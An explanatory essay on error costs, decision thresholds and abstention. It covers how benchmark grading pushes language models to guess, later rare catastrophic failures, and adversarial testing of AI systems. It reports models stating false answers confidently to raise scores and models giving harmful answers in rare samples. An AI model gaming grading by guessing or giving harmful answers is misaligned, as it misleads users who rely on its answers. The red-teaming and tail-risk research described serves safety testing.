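The threshold formula can also fail when a program ranks cases well but gives the wrong probabilities. A user can instead try different thresholds on past cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, did this with decision trees, choosing the threshold on cases held out of the training. On nine of 12 datasets, the chosen threshold led to lower costs than the formula's. It also beat weighting on seven datasets, tied on two and lost on three. This method also keeps costs out of the training, but it requires past outcomes as well as a cost ratio.

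*When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared such tuning with SMOTE on 45 tasks. It measured performance by F1, which combines the share of events that a model catches with the share of its warnings that come true. The table shows the average gain over the same kind of model with a threshold of 50 percent and no resampling.

| Model | Tuned threshold | SMOTE and tuned threshold |
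|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | +0.044 | +0.005 |
| Gradient boosting (many small trees built in sequence) | +0.057 | +0.036 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | +0.101 | +0.092 |
| Neural network | +0.035 | +0.170 |

Three of the four models did better with tuning alone than with SMOTE and tuning. SMOTE with tuning had the higher average gain in F1 (0.076, against 0.059 for tuning alone) only because of the neural network. The evidence is limited because 30 of the 45 tasks used artificial data and F1 doesn't include the user's costs.

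Musayev also warns against relying on one dataset. On a widely used set of credit card records with 492 frauds among 284,807 purchases, tuning did not improve the random forest, even though that model gained the most from tuning across the 45 tasks. A model's calibration error also didn't predict how much it would gain from tuning, which makes sense because even perfect probabilities need the right threshold.

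Published results may overstate how well SMOTE and its variants work. Intharah and colleagues found that new variants beat the original in 79 percent of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but that independent studies found smaller gains with strong models and tuned thresholds. They also estimate that 37 percent of applications resample the whole dataset before setting aside test cases. The test set may then include synthetic cases that lie between real cases used in training, which makes the test too easy. They want researchers who propose new variants to compare them with class weights and a tuned threshold, and to report calibration.

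Weights have a different problem in large neural networks, where their effect can fade during training. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with errors on one animal counting up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labeled as dogs, but most of this effect was gone after enough passes through the training data.

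The likely reason is that a large network can label every training image correctly. A small model has to get some cases wrong to get others right, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A network with no training errors has no such trade-off. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later explained mathematically why the effect of weighting fades.

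In practice, the weights may still matter. When Byrd and Lipton used extreme weights, a language model usually trained for three or four passes through the data took more than 100 to settle. A penalty on large parameters also preserved some of the weights' effect. But then how much more one kind of error counts than another depends on when training stops or how large the penalty is, and nobody chose those settings to represent the harm from errors. Undersampling had a lasting effect because it changed which images the network saw.

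These networks also pose a problem for the separation argument. Training keeps pushing their probabilities toward 0 and 1 even after they label every training example correctly, which can make them overconfident about new cases. Someone has to recalibrate the probabilities on cases left out of training before applying a threshold.

*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026), which studied programs that combine many decision trees, recommends such a step after resampling and reports that it brought calibration roughly back to its original level in every case tested. For anyone who needs calibrated probabilities, the paper recommends class weights, because they raised the average calibration error only from 0.052 to 0.058. But weights that follow Elkan's rule are supposed to change the stated probabilities, because that is how they move the threshold. If the probabilities hardly changed, the weights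 may not have changed many decisions.

### Too few floods to check the forecast

To recalibrate a program or tune its threshold, people need past cases in which the event happened. Suppose a program gave a 2 percent chance of a flood in each of 500 springs. If it was right, about 10 of those springs should have had floods, but chance could easily produce any number from 4 to 16. The observed rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 percent, too wide a range to show which side of the town's threshold the true chance is on. Collecting that much evidence for a single river would take at least five centuries.

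Weiss's *Mining with Rarity* distinguishes events that are rare compared with others from events with few examples in total. If one percent of ten million purchases are fraudulent, there are 100,000 frauds to learn from, which is plenty, but if one percent of 1,000 springs bring a flood, there are only 10 floods. Those floods may also have different causes, such as ice jams and heavy rain, leaving only a few examples of each. Copying the examples or interpolating new ones between them adds no information about floods that nobody has recorded.

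Putting the costs into training doesn't avoid this problem. With a weight of 49 on each flood, the program may learn accidental details of the few floods in its data. In Musayev's tests, the benefit of tuning also fell, from 0.120 with 15 to 40 ordinary cases per event to 0.045 with more than 100, plausibly because the tuning data contained too few events. The town might do better to combine its records with those of similar rivers.

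### Users who get only a label, and users who disagree

Jeffrey's solution requires the user to see a probability, but many users get only a label. Common software libraries use a 50 percent threshold to convert probabilities to labels unless the programmer changes it. Musayev notes that almost none of the fraud studies under review reported a threshold, so it was probably 50 percent. Rudner's argument applies to these labels, because whoever sets the threshold has decided how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

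The provider can still keep the costs out of training and use them only to choose the threshold. If users have different costs, it can help to add labels with different thresholds. A river service could issue a yellow warning when the chance of a flood is above 2 percent and a red one when it is above 10 percent. The levee town would buy sandbags at the yellow warning, and the farmer would wait for the red one.

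Patients often weigh the possible errors differently. One might choose surgery at a probability of 10 percent, and another, who dreads surgery, only at 20 percent. Both can use the same calibrated probability, but a program that gives only labels for the 10 percent threshold will recommend some operations that the second patient wouldn't want.

Probabilities are also useful when people can't agree on the costs. Suppose one council member thinks a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and another thinks it is 100 times as bad. Their thresholds are about 4.8 percent and 1 percent. If the forecast is 0.5 percent, both will vote against sandbags, and if it is 10 percent, both will vote for them. They need to agree on the costs only when the forecast falls between their thresholds. If the town put the costs into the program's training, they would have to agree before the program was built.

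## Declining to answer: what right-or-wrong grading does to language models

A forecaster who gives only labels has one more option in a doubtful case, which is to give no label. Zero-one loss has no entry for this. C. K. Chow, who studied programs that recognize written characters, worked out when such a program should decline, in papers from 1957 and 1970 that *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) lists among its sources. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and declining costs d. If the most probable label has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average. Answering is therefore at least as good as declining when:

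p ≥ 1 − d

If d is 0.2, the program should answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure. It would leave the terrier photograph unlabeled, because its best guess had a probability of only 60 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program needs to determine only whether the probability reaches 80 percent, not its exact value. With two labels and a d above one half, the program should never decline, since the more probable label always has a probability of at least 50 percent.

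Many exams give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and a blank. Declining then scores the same as an error, so d is 1, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right has a better expected score than a blank. Someone who guesses 1,000 strangers' birthdays at random will get about 3 right and about 997 wrong, and will outscore someone who admits to knowing none of them.

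### Ten tests and their credit for "I don't know"

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state false things with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that exam-style grading helps hallucination persist. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

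"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an explanation in two parts. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from patterns. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the paper expects the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the documents contain no errors. The number of facts that appear only once is used to estimate how many facts the collection leaves out.

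Later training could teach the model to decline. But developers choose between models and training methods partly by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for declining:

| Benchmark | What earns points | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Choosing the right option | None |
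| BBH, Humanity's Last Exam | Choosing or writing the right answer | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | An answer equivalent to the correct one | None |
| IFEval | Following the instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Computer code that passes its tests | None |
| WildBench | A rating from 1 to 10 by a language model | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its guidelines suggest a score of 5 or 6 for a fair response with factual errors, while "I don't know" might get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful.

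*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The last three rows of the table show the same answers scored with different penalties.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Declined | 63.2% | 2.6% |
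| Points per 100 questions, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Points if each error costs 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Points if each error costs 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

GPT-5-mini had lower accuracy than o4-mini, which gave almost four times as many false answers. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess, its accuracy rose to 21.8 percent, slightly above o4-mini's, but its error rate rose to 76.7 percent. It gave almost ten more wrong answers for each additional right one.

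### Stating the price of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

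This is positive, and answering beats declining, only when p is above the target t. At targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, a wrong answer loses 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A penalty of 3 would suit someone who saves 10 minutes with a right answer and loses 30 with a wrong one.

The rule is Chow's with d equal to 1 − t, on a different scale. Human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, and that existing benchmarks should adopt it because separate hallucination tests get little attention. If the question states the penalty, a model can guess when it is zero and decline to answer when it is large.

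In 2026 they tested whether this would change which methods look good. They used a simple safeguard in which a model answers a question twice and declines if the answers disagree. The table shows average scores on SimpleQA without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
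| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers accuracy in every case and raises every penalized score, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than they would have done by declining every question.

### A benchmark that subtracts points

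In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, and declining leaves it unchanged, so answering raises a model's expected score when its confidence is above 50 percent. Scores run from −100 to 100. At the launch, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to answer a difficult question wrongly than correctly.

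Scores are now much higher, although the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page in early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and 79 percent accuracy. It therefore got about 12 percent of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9 percent. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −29, so the model still answers too readily for a user who needs to be 90 percent sure.

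The page also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. For Claude Fable 5.2, the rate is more than half. The lowest rate is 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models, followed by 8 percent for a small model called LFM3-1.7B. This rate is a poor guide by itself, because a program that declined every question would have a perfect rate of zero.

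Both measures now count toward the company's overall ranking of models. The machine-learning writer Raschka gives their weights as 10 percent for accuracy and 5 percent for avoiding hallucination. This is a real concession to Kalai's argument, but combining the measures this way can lower a model's score when it learns something. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. If it then learns one of the 9 answers and gives it, its accuracy rises to 80 percent, but its hallucination rate rises from 12/21 to 12/20. The two measures' combined contribution to its overall score falls from 10.04 points to 10.00. A score of right minus wrong answers would rise from 67 to 68.

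### Whether models respond to the penalty

A stated penalty is useful only if models adjust to it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 trivia questions. With a target of 0.75, the models declined 20 percent of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 percent. But with that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the figure by less than one percentage point. Without the line, the models declined slightly less often at the higher target, so they were responding to the wording rather than to the penalty for an error. The larger models in Kalai's 2026 test did better and, with one exception, declined more often as the target rose.

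Moon also applied the target outside the model. This method asks the model whether its own answer is correct, converts the response into a calibrated probability, and withholds the answer if that probability is below the target. At targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, it let through 46, 17 and 4 percent of the answers, of which 71, 82 and 89 percent were right. The method applies the separation argument to language models, and it depends on calibration in the same way. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on one collection of trivia and used them on another, the method did worse at a target of 0.75 than declining everything.

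Training can make a model respond to the target directly, though an early attempt failed. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure to a step in a common training method. The method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong:

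| Penalty | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | +1 and −1 |
| 9 | 1 and −9 | −4 | 5 | +1 and −1 |

The division cancels the penalty, so the model learns the same thing from both. The penalty matters only when the responses to a question include right answers, wrong answers and refusals. That mix was rare.

He and colleagues left out the division. Very large penalties could then dominate training, so the researchers gradually scaled down all rewards at high targets. This scaling doesn't change when answering is worthwhile. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19 to about 49 percent, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still short of the 90 percent target.

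The new training helped least with obscure facts, where a model most needs to decline. On competition mathematics, the average shortfall from the target was 9 percentage points, compared with 26 for a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. On a checked version of SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, it was 38 points, compared with 39. The new training halved the points lost on that test, but declining every question would still have scored better.

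He and colleagues also compared their method with one that trains a model to state its confidence and applies the target afterwards. With all the questions pooled, their method scored higher with the larger model (0.261 against 0.236) and lower with the smaller one (0.214 against 0.235). These results don't settle whether the penalty for an error should be applied during training or when deciding whether to answer.

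Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a model with targets of 0.5 and 0.9 and then tested it at 0.75, where it answered 1 percent of the questions. Adding the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to at least 93 percent. A user who wanted a short answer could have removed the caution by accident.

### How much of the problem is grading

Kalai and colleagues support their claim that benchmarks perpetuate hallucination with a logical argument and a survey of ten tests. They did not test it by changing a leaderboard and observing how developers responded. They also say that false answers begin in the first stage of training, before anyone grades the model. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so lower accuracy does not always prevent the release of a more cautious model.

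Models also differ too much for public benchmarks to be the whole explanation. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbes and allowed them to respond "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5 percent to 92 percent, although the developers all work in a field with the same well-known leaderboards. The training experiment by He and colleagues is better evidence that scoring matters, because changing the rewards produced a model that declined more often. But developers can change training rewards without waiting for anyone to reform a benchmark.

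*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a penalty also can't give a model an accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model estimates a 90 percent chance of being right but is right only 60 percent of the time. With a target of 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Chow's rule has the same weakness. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that the rule does badly when the probabilities are far off. The penalty at least exposes the overconfidence, since the model scores below zero.

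### When silence is expensive

Declining also has drawbacks. InfoQ (2025) quotes a reader's reaction to an OpenAI model that would answer "I don't know" to more than half of the questions: "Nobody would use something that did that". That figure comes from a test full of obscure questions, such as the years in which a 19th-century Mexican politician was vice president, which weakens the objection. People who ask a chatbot for help with a recipe would see far fewer refusals.

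The case for right-or-wrong grading is stronger for tasks where a failed attempt does little harm. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding confidence targets to SWE-bench, which tests computer programming. But Artificial Analysis, which penalizes false facts, thinks attempts that might not work are useful when someone is writing new software. A low target makes sense if a programmer can test the code in a minute, but it should be much higher if a mistake could go unnoticed until it deletes customers' records.

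Kalai and colleagues accept that a single penalty treats all wrong answers alike. In their examples, inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity, and overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study. They would ideally match the penalty to the harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the user. Users also rarely state a target, so in practice the developer has to choose one.

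Different questions can have different confidence targets, but a target still treats every wrong answer to the same question alike. Suppose the levee town could pay an engineer $500,000 to find out for certain whether the river will flood, in time to buy sandbags if necessary. Hiring the engineer is the cheapest choice when the probability of a flood is between about 1 and 50 percent, so a forecaster who wants to help the town should decline to answer in that range. But if the probability is 5 percent, a forecaster with a confidence target of 90 percent will answer that there will be no flood, because the forecaster is 95 percent sure of it.

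## Very rare and very costly errors: the limits of average cost

The levee town could fix most of its mistakes by combining sound probabilities with the right costs. This is much harder when an error is so rare that nobody has seen it happen. Suppose a program controls the gate of a dam. An engineer can check each operation for $100, and an unchecked mistake would flood a valley and cost $100 million. The mistake costs a million times as much as the check, so the check is worth paying for if the chance of a mistake is above one in a million.

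The program has completed 10,000 operations in a simulator without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of a clean record over n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05:

upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an unchecked operation has an expected loss of $30,000, 300 times the price of the check. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, which would take more than 800 years at a real gate with ten operations a day.

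The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not a best guess. An engineer who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely would now expect a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the expected loss would still be 100 times the price of the check. An engineer who knows that a mechanical lock limits how far the gate can open could reasonably estimate a much lower rate, but the evidence for it would be the lock, not the clean record. Even a program that fails once in 100,000 operations, which is ten times too often, has about a 90 percent chance of passing 10,000 trials without a mistake.

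Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars. If one accident outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving, a company should not release a car that causes more than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that a car meets this standard would take about 300 million test miles without an accident.

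Language models have a similar problem because so many people use them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that with a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million failure happens once a day on average.

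A larger test doesn't help if it differs from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI researchers predicted how often a new model would misbehave after its release. They took real conversations with the previous model and had the new one write the next reply. The results draw on about 1.3 million conversations. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rates, but one kind of misbehavior, predicted to happen 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, happened 35.2 times. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the real product. The 3/n bound accounts for chance in sampling, but not for such differences.

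### When disasters have no typical size

The dam's $100 million is a single figure, but real floods, wars and market crashes vary enormously in size. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, argues that a good record on yes-or-no questions therefore says little about losses. Let P(x) be the probability that the damage exceeds x. The expected damage from all events above a threshold K is:

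K × P(K) + ∫ from K to ∞ of P(x) dx

K × P(K) is the expected damage if every disaster just reaches the threshold K. The integral also includes the damage beyond K. For a standard normal distribution and a threshold with a 1 percent chance, the total is only about 1.14 times K × P(K). For a Pareto distribution, where P(x) falls in proportion to x^(−α), the total is α/(α − 1) times K × P(K). The "80/20" distribution, named for the finding that 20 percent of Italians owned 80 percent of the land, has an α of about 1.16, so the total is more than seven times K × P(K).

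This can change the levee town's decision. Suppose the chance of a flood is 1 percent, below the town's threshold of 2 percent. If every flood costs $50 million, the expected damage is $0.5 million, and the town should not spend $1 million on sandbags. If damage instead starts at $50 million and follows the 80/20 distribution, the expected damage is about $3.6 million, and the town should buy the sandbags. A forecaster who gives a 1 percent chance of a flood has the same expected Brier score in both cases.

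Taleb tells of a trader who expected the market to rise but had bet on a fall. The bet was consistent with the forecast. If the market has a 90 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling 20 percent, it falls by 1.1 percent on average. In 2007, the bank Morgan Stanley made the mistake of preparing for a real estate "collapse" with a position that would gain from a mild decline but lose heavily from a severe one, so it was unprotected even though it was right about the decline.

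When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from major pandemics over about 2,500 years. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, report an estimated α below 1 for these deaths. A pandemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it may depend mostly on pandemics worse than any on record. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo also say that even for an 80/20 distribution, it would take 10¹⁴ observations to estimate the average as reliably as 30 do for a normal distribution.

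### Taleb and Tetlock

The psychologist Philip Tetlock is known for forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, which used the Brier score to find and train unusually good forecasters. Taleb and his coauthors called the use of such tournaments to assess extreme risks a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments were never meant to assess such risks. The organizers chose questions that would soon have answers, about events with roughly a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Tetlock and his coauthors concede that nobody has tested whether their methods work for very rare disasters.

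They add that anyone who recommends precautions must also judge probabilities, if only to ignore frivolous warnings. They ask what a prudent president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1 to 10 percent.

*The Probability Conflation* (Taleb, Richman and colleagues, 2023) answers that skill at predicting P(K) provides "no information" about the expected damage. Taleb and Tetlock had earlier written, in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), that yes-or-no bets capture real exposures poorly. Tetlock now cites that paper as recognizing that the two approaches are complementary, while Taleb thinks it says the opposite.

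The claim of "no information" is too strong, because the expected damage above K is P(K), the probability of an event above K, multiplied by the average damage of such events. If that average stays the same, a rise in the probability from 1 to 10 percent makes the expected damage ten times as large. But Taleb is right that the average may change too. In his example, greater uncertainty makes a quantity less likely to pass a threshold but raises the expected amount above it. So a good record in forecasting tournaments doesn't show that a forecaster knows how bad the worst events could be.

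### Losses that nobody can recover from

Average cost can also mislead when a single loss prevents all future gains. Suppose a company can earn a safe $1 million a year. A riskier plan earns $3 million in 95 percent of years, but in the other 5 percent the company loses its $20 million in savings and closes. The risky plan looks better because it earns $1.85 million a year on average, but a company that followed it would have only about a 36 percent chance of surviving 20 years.

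The yearly average leaves out the earnings that the company loses by closing. If the company had 40 more years of safe earnings ahead, closing would cost it $60 million instead of $20 million, and the risky plan would lose $0.15 million a year on average. So expected cost can handle this case if the cost of ruin includes what would be lost in the future. Including that is feasible for a company, but much harder when the loss is a species or a civilization.

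This problem is severe for programs that learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. It instead lets the program ask a supervisor for help. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the program acts alone only if its situation is close enough to a familiar one, and otherwise asks. This requires a good measure of closeness and a supervisor who knows the answer in time.

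### A good average with one fatal mistake

Suppose the dam program has to learn which of 1,000 rules for operating the gate is always right. It follows the majority of the remaining rules and discards every rule that turns out to be wrong. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the program can make at most nine mistakes. Over a million operations, its error rate would be below 0.001 percent, but one of those mistakes could still flood the valley.

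Guarantees of this kind become weak when the losses are large. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* explains that the guaranteed limits often grow in proportion to the gap between the best and worst possible results. If each mistake could cost up to $100 million, a limit of nine mistakes guarantees only that the total will not exceed $900 million.

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring catastrophes separately. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. He judges a program by its probability of causing a catastrophe and, separately, by its total reward if it does not cause one, so that a program can't make up for a higher risk of disaster with better everyday performance.

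To lower the risk, Christiano suggests that before the program acts in the real world, its developers search for imaginary situations in which it makes a catastrophic decision. They would add these situations to its training with the worst possible reward, and repeat until they find no more. Searching every situation would take far too long, so a second program would play the environment and try to provoke a catastrophe. Christiano warns that this approach has serious problems and doesn't think it can work on its own.

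He also assumes that some way of behaving never leads to a catastrophe, whatever happens. A commenter objected that this is a strong assumption if a judge looks only at outcomes, because an earthquake could destroy the dam however the program operates the gate. The judge therefore has to determine whether the program made a terrible decision, which is harder than determining whether the valley flooded.

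### Minimax and the average of the worst cases

The minimax rule ignores probabilities and chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. If L(a, y) is the loss from action a under outcome y, the rule is:

choose the action a with the smallest value of: max over y of L(a, y)

For the levee town, the worst outcome costs $1 million with sandbags and $50 million without them, so under minimax the town buys them. It would buy them even if the chance of a flood were one in a billion or the sandbags cost $49 million. Minimax makes more sense when an opponent chooses the outcome, as in Christiano's game between two programs.

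Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss in the worst share s of cases. If V(u) is the loss that the town exceeds with probability u, then:

CVaR = (1/s) × ∫ from 0 to s of V(u) du

With a 5 percent chance of a flood and s set to 10 percent, floods make up half of the worst 10 percent of cases. Doing nothing therefore has a CVaR of $25 million, compared with $1 million for buying sandbags. Setting s to 100 percent gives the ordinary average, and smaller values bring the rule closer to minimax.

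| Chance of a flood | Lowest average cost | Minimax | Lowest CVaR, worst 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | Buy sandbags | Buy sandbags | Buy sandbags |
| 1 percent | Do nothing | Buy sandbags | Buy sandbags |
| One in a million | Do nothing | Buy sandbags | Do nothing |

Banks have often used V(u) by itself, under the name value at risk. With u at 10 percent, doing nothing has a value at risk of zero, because the chance of a flood is below 10 percent. If a flood cost $5 billion, value at risk would still be zero, but CVaR would rise to $2.5 billion. This is one reason Taleb considers CVaR the better measure.

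When every flood costs the same, though, CVaR adds little. Using the worst 10 percent of cases lowers the town's threshold from 2 percent to 0.2 percent, which the council could also do by keeping the average and multiplying the damage by ten. CVaR is more useful when the damage varies, but then someone has to estimate the worst losses from very few examples, and CVaR, like the average, is infinite if α is 1 or less.

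### A cap on misses

Neyman and Egon Pearson developed another approach in the 1930s for statistical tests. It limits how often one kind of error may happen and then makes the other as rare as possible. For flood warnings:

minimize the false alarm rate, subject to: miss rate ≤ m

The next table uses hypothetical curves that Tetlock and his coauthors draw for a skilled and an ordinary forecaster, based roughly on tournament results. The last column gives the cost ratio for which each cap would be the best choice for the skilled forecaster, if floods happen in 5 springs out of 100.

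| Highest miss rate allowed | False alarm rate, skilled forecaster | False alarm rate, ordinary forecaster | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% | 12 |
| 16% | 50% | 67% | 31 |
| 1% | 90% | 96% | 118 |

The implied ratio is the number of extra false alarms it takes to catch one more flood. Near the 1 percent cap, raising the skilled forecaster's false alarm rate by one percentage point lowers the miss rate by about 0.16 points. There are 19 dry springs for each flood, so that number is 19/0.16, or about 118. Stopping at the cap makes sense if a miss is about 118 times as bad as a false alarm.

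A regulator who sets the cap has therefore chosen a cost ratio without stating it. As with Peirce's score, the ratio depends on the base rate. If floods came in only 1 spring out of 100, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 615. People may still find it easier to agree on a cap than on the price of a human life. But they may be unable to check whether a forecaster meets the cap, because by the 3/n rule, showing that the miss rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 floods without a miss.

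### Looking for failures on purpose

Random tests rarely find rare failures, so testers can concentrate on the situations most likely to cause them. Uesato and his colleagues at DeepMind tried this on a simulated car and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. In a typical case, the humanoid fell once in 110,000 attempts. With random testing, the researchers would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall, which is more attempts than they had used to train it.

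The researchers trained a second program to predict which starting positions would lead to a fall, using records from earlier, clumsier versions of the humanoid. Testing the positions with the highest predicted risk typically found a fall after 33 attempts, about 3,100 times fewer than random testing. For the car, the same method found a crash with 198 times fewer attempts.

Testers who look for failures this way will overestimate the risk unless they correct for how they chose the cases. If they test a position 100 times as often as it would normally occur, they should count each fall from it as one-hundredth of a fall. With this weighting, 15,000 attempts were enough for a 95 percent chance of estimating the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with about 510,000 attempts for random testing.

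The method assumes that the finished program fails in ways related to how its earlier versions failed. If training has introduced a new kind of failure, the search may miss it, so a search that finds no failures does not prove that the program is safe.

Angell and colleagues adapted such methods to language models. They altered models to make harmful answers more common, then weighted the results to recover the original rates. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Such answers are easy to miss when each request is tried only once. One model answered 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests harmfully when asked once, but 74 percent at least once in 10,000 tries.

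Jones and colleagues instead extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small test. They used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is impressive for a test a hundredth of the size, but a tenfold error in the failure rate can easily change a decision about the dam.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They keep the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, generate similar ones, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, six stages reach one-in-a-million events. They used the method to measure how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers. Repeating it for many thresholds would trace the curve P(x) needed for Taleb's integral. But the prompts are artificial,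 and the researchers warn that the results do not estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

### When precaution costs too much

When a rule emphasizes the worst cases, every decision can end up depending on imaginary disasters. Suppose a critic claims that each operation of the dam gate has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing 10¹⁸ dollars of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion per operation, so the town should never use the gate. If the engineer replies that the chance is a thousand times smaller, the critic can make the imagined damage a thousand times larger. Expected cost avoids this problem only if the probabilities fall at least as fast as the losses grow. Minimax is more vulnerable because the critic doesn't have to give a probability.

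Tetlock and his coauthors warn that extreme caution lets anyone with a frightening enough story veto any technology, and they mention genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and his coauthors accept that some warnings are frivolous, so they apply their strictest standard, which demands "evidence of no harm", only to threats that can multiply and affect a whole system, as a contagious disease can. This limit rules out many stories, but deciding whether a new technology is such a threat still requires judging what is likely to happen.

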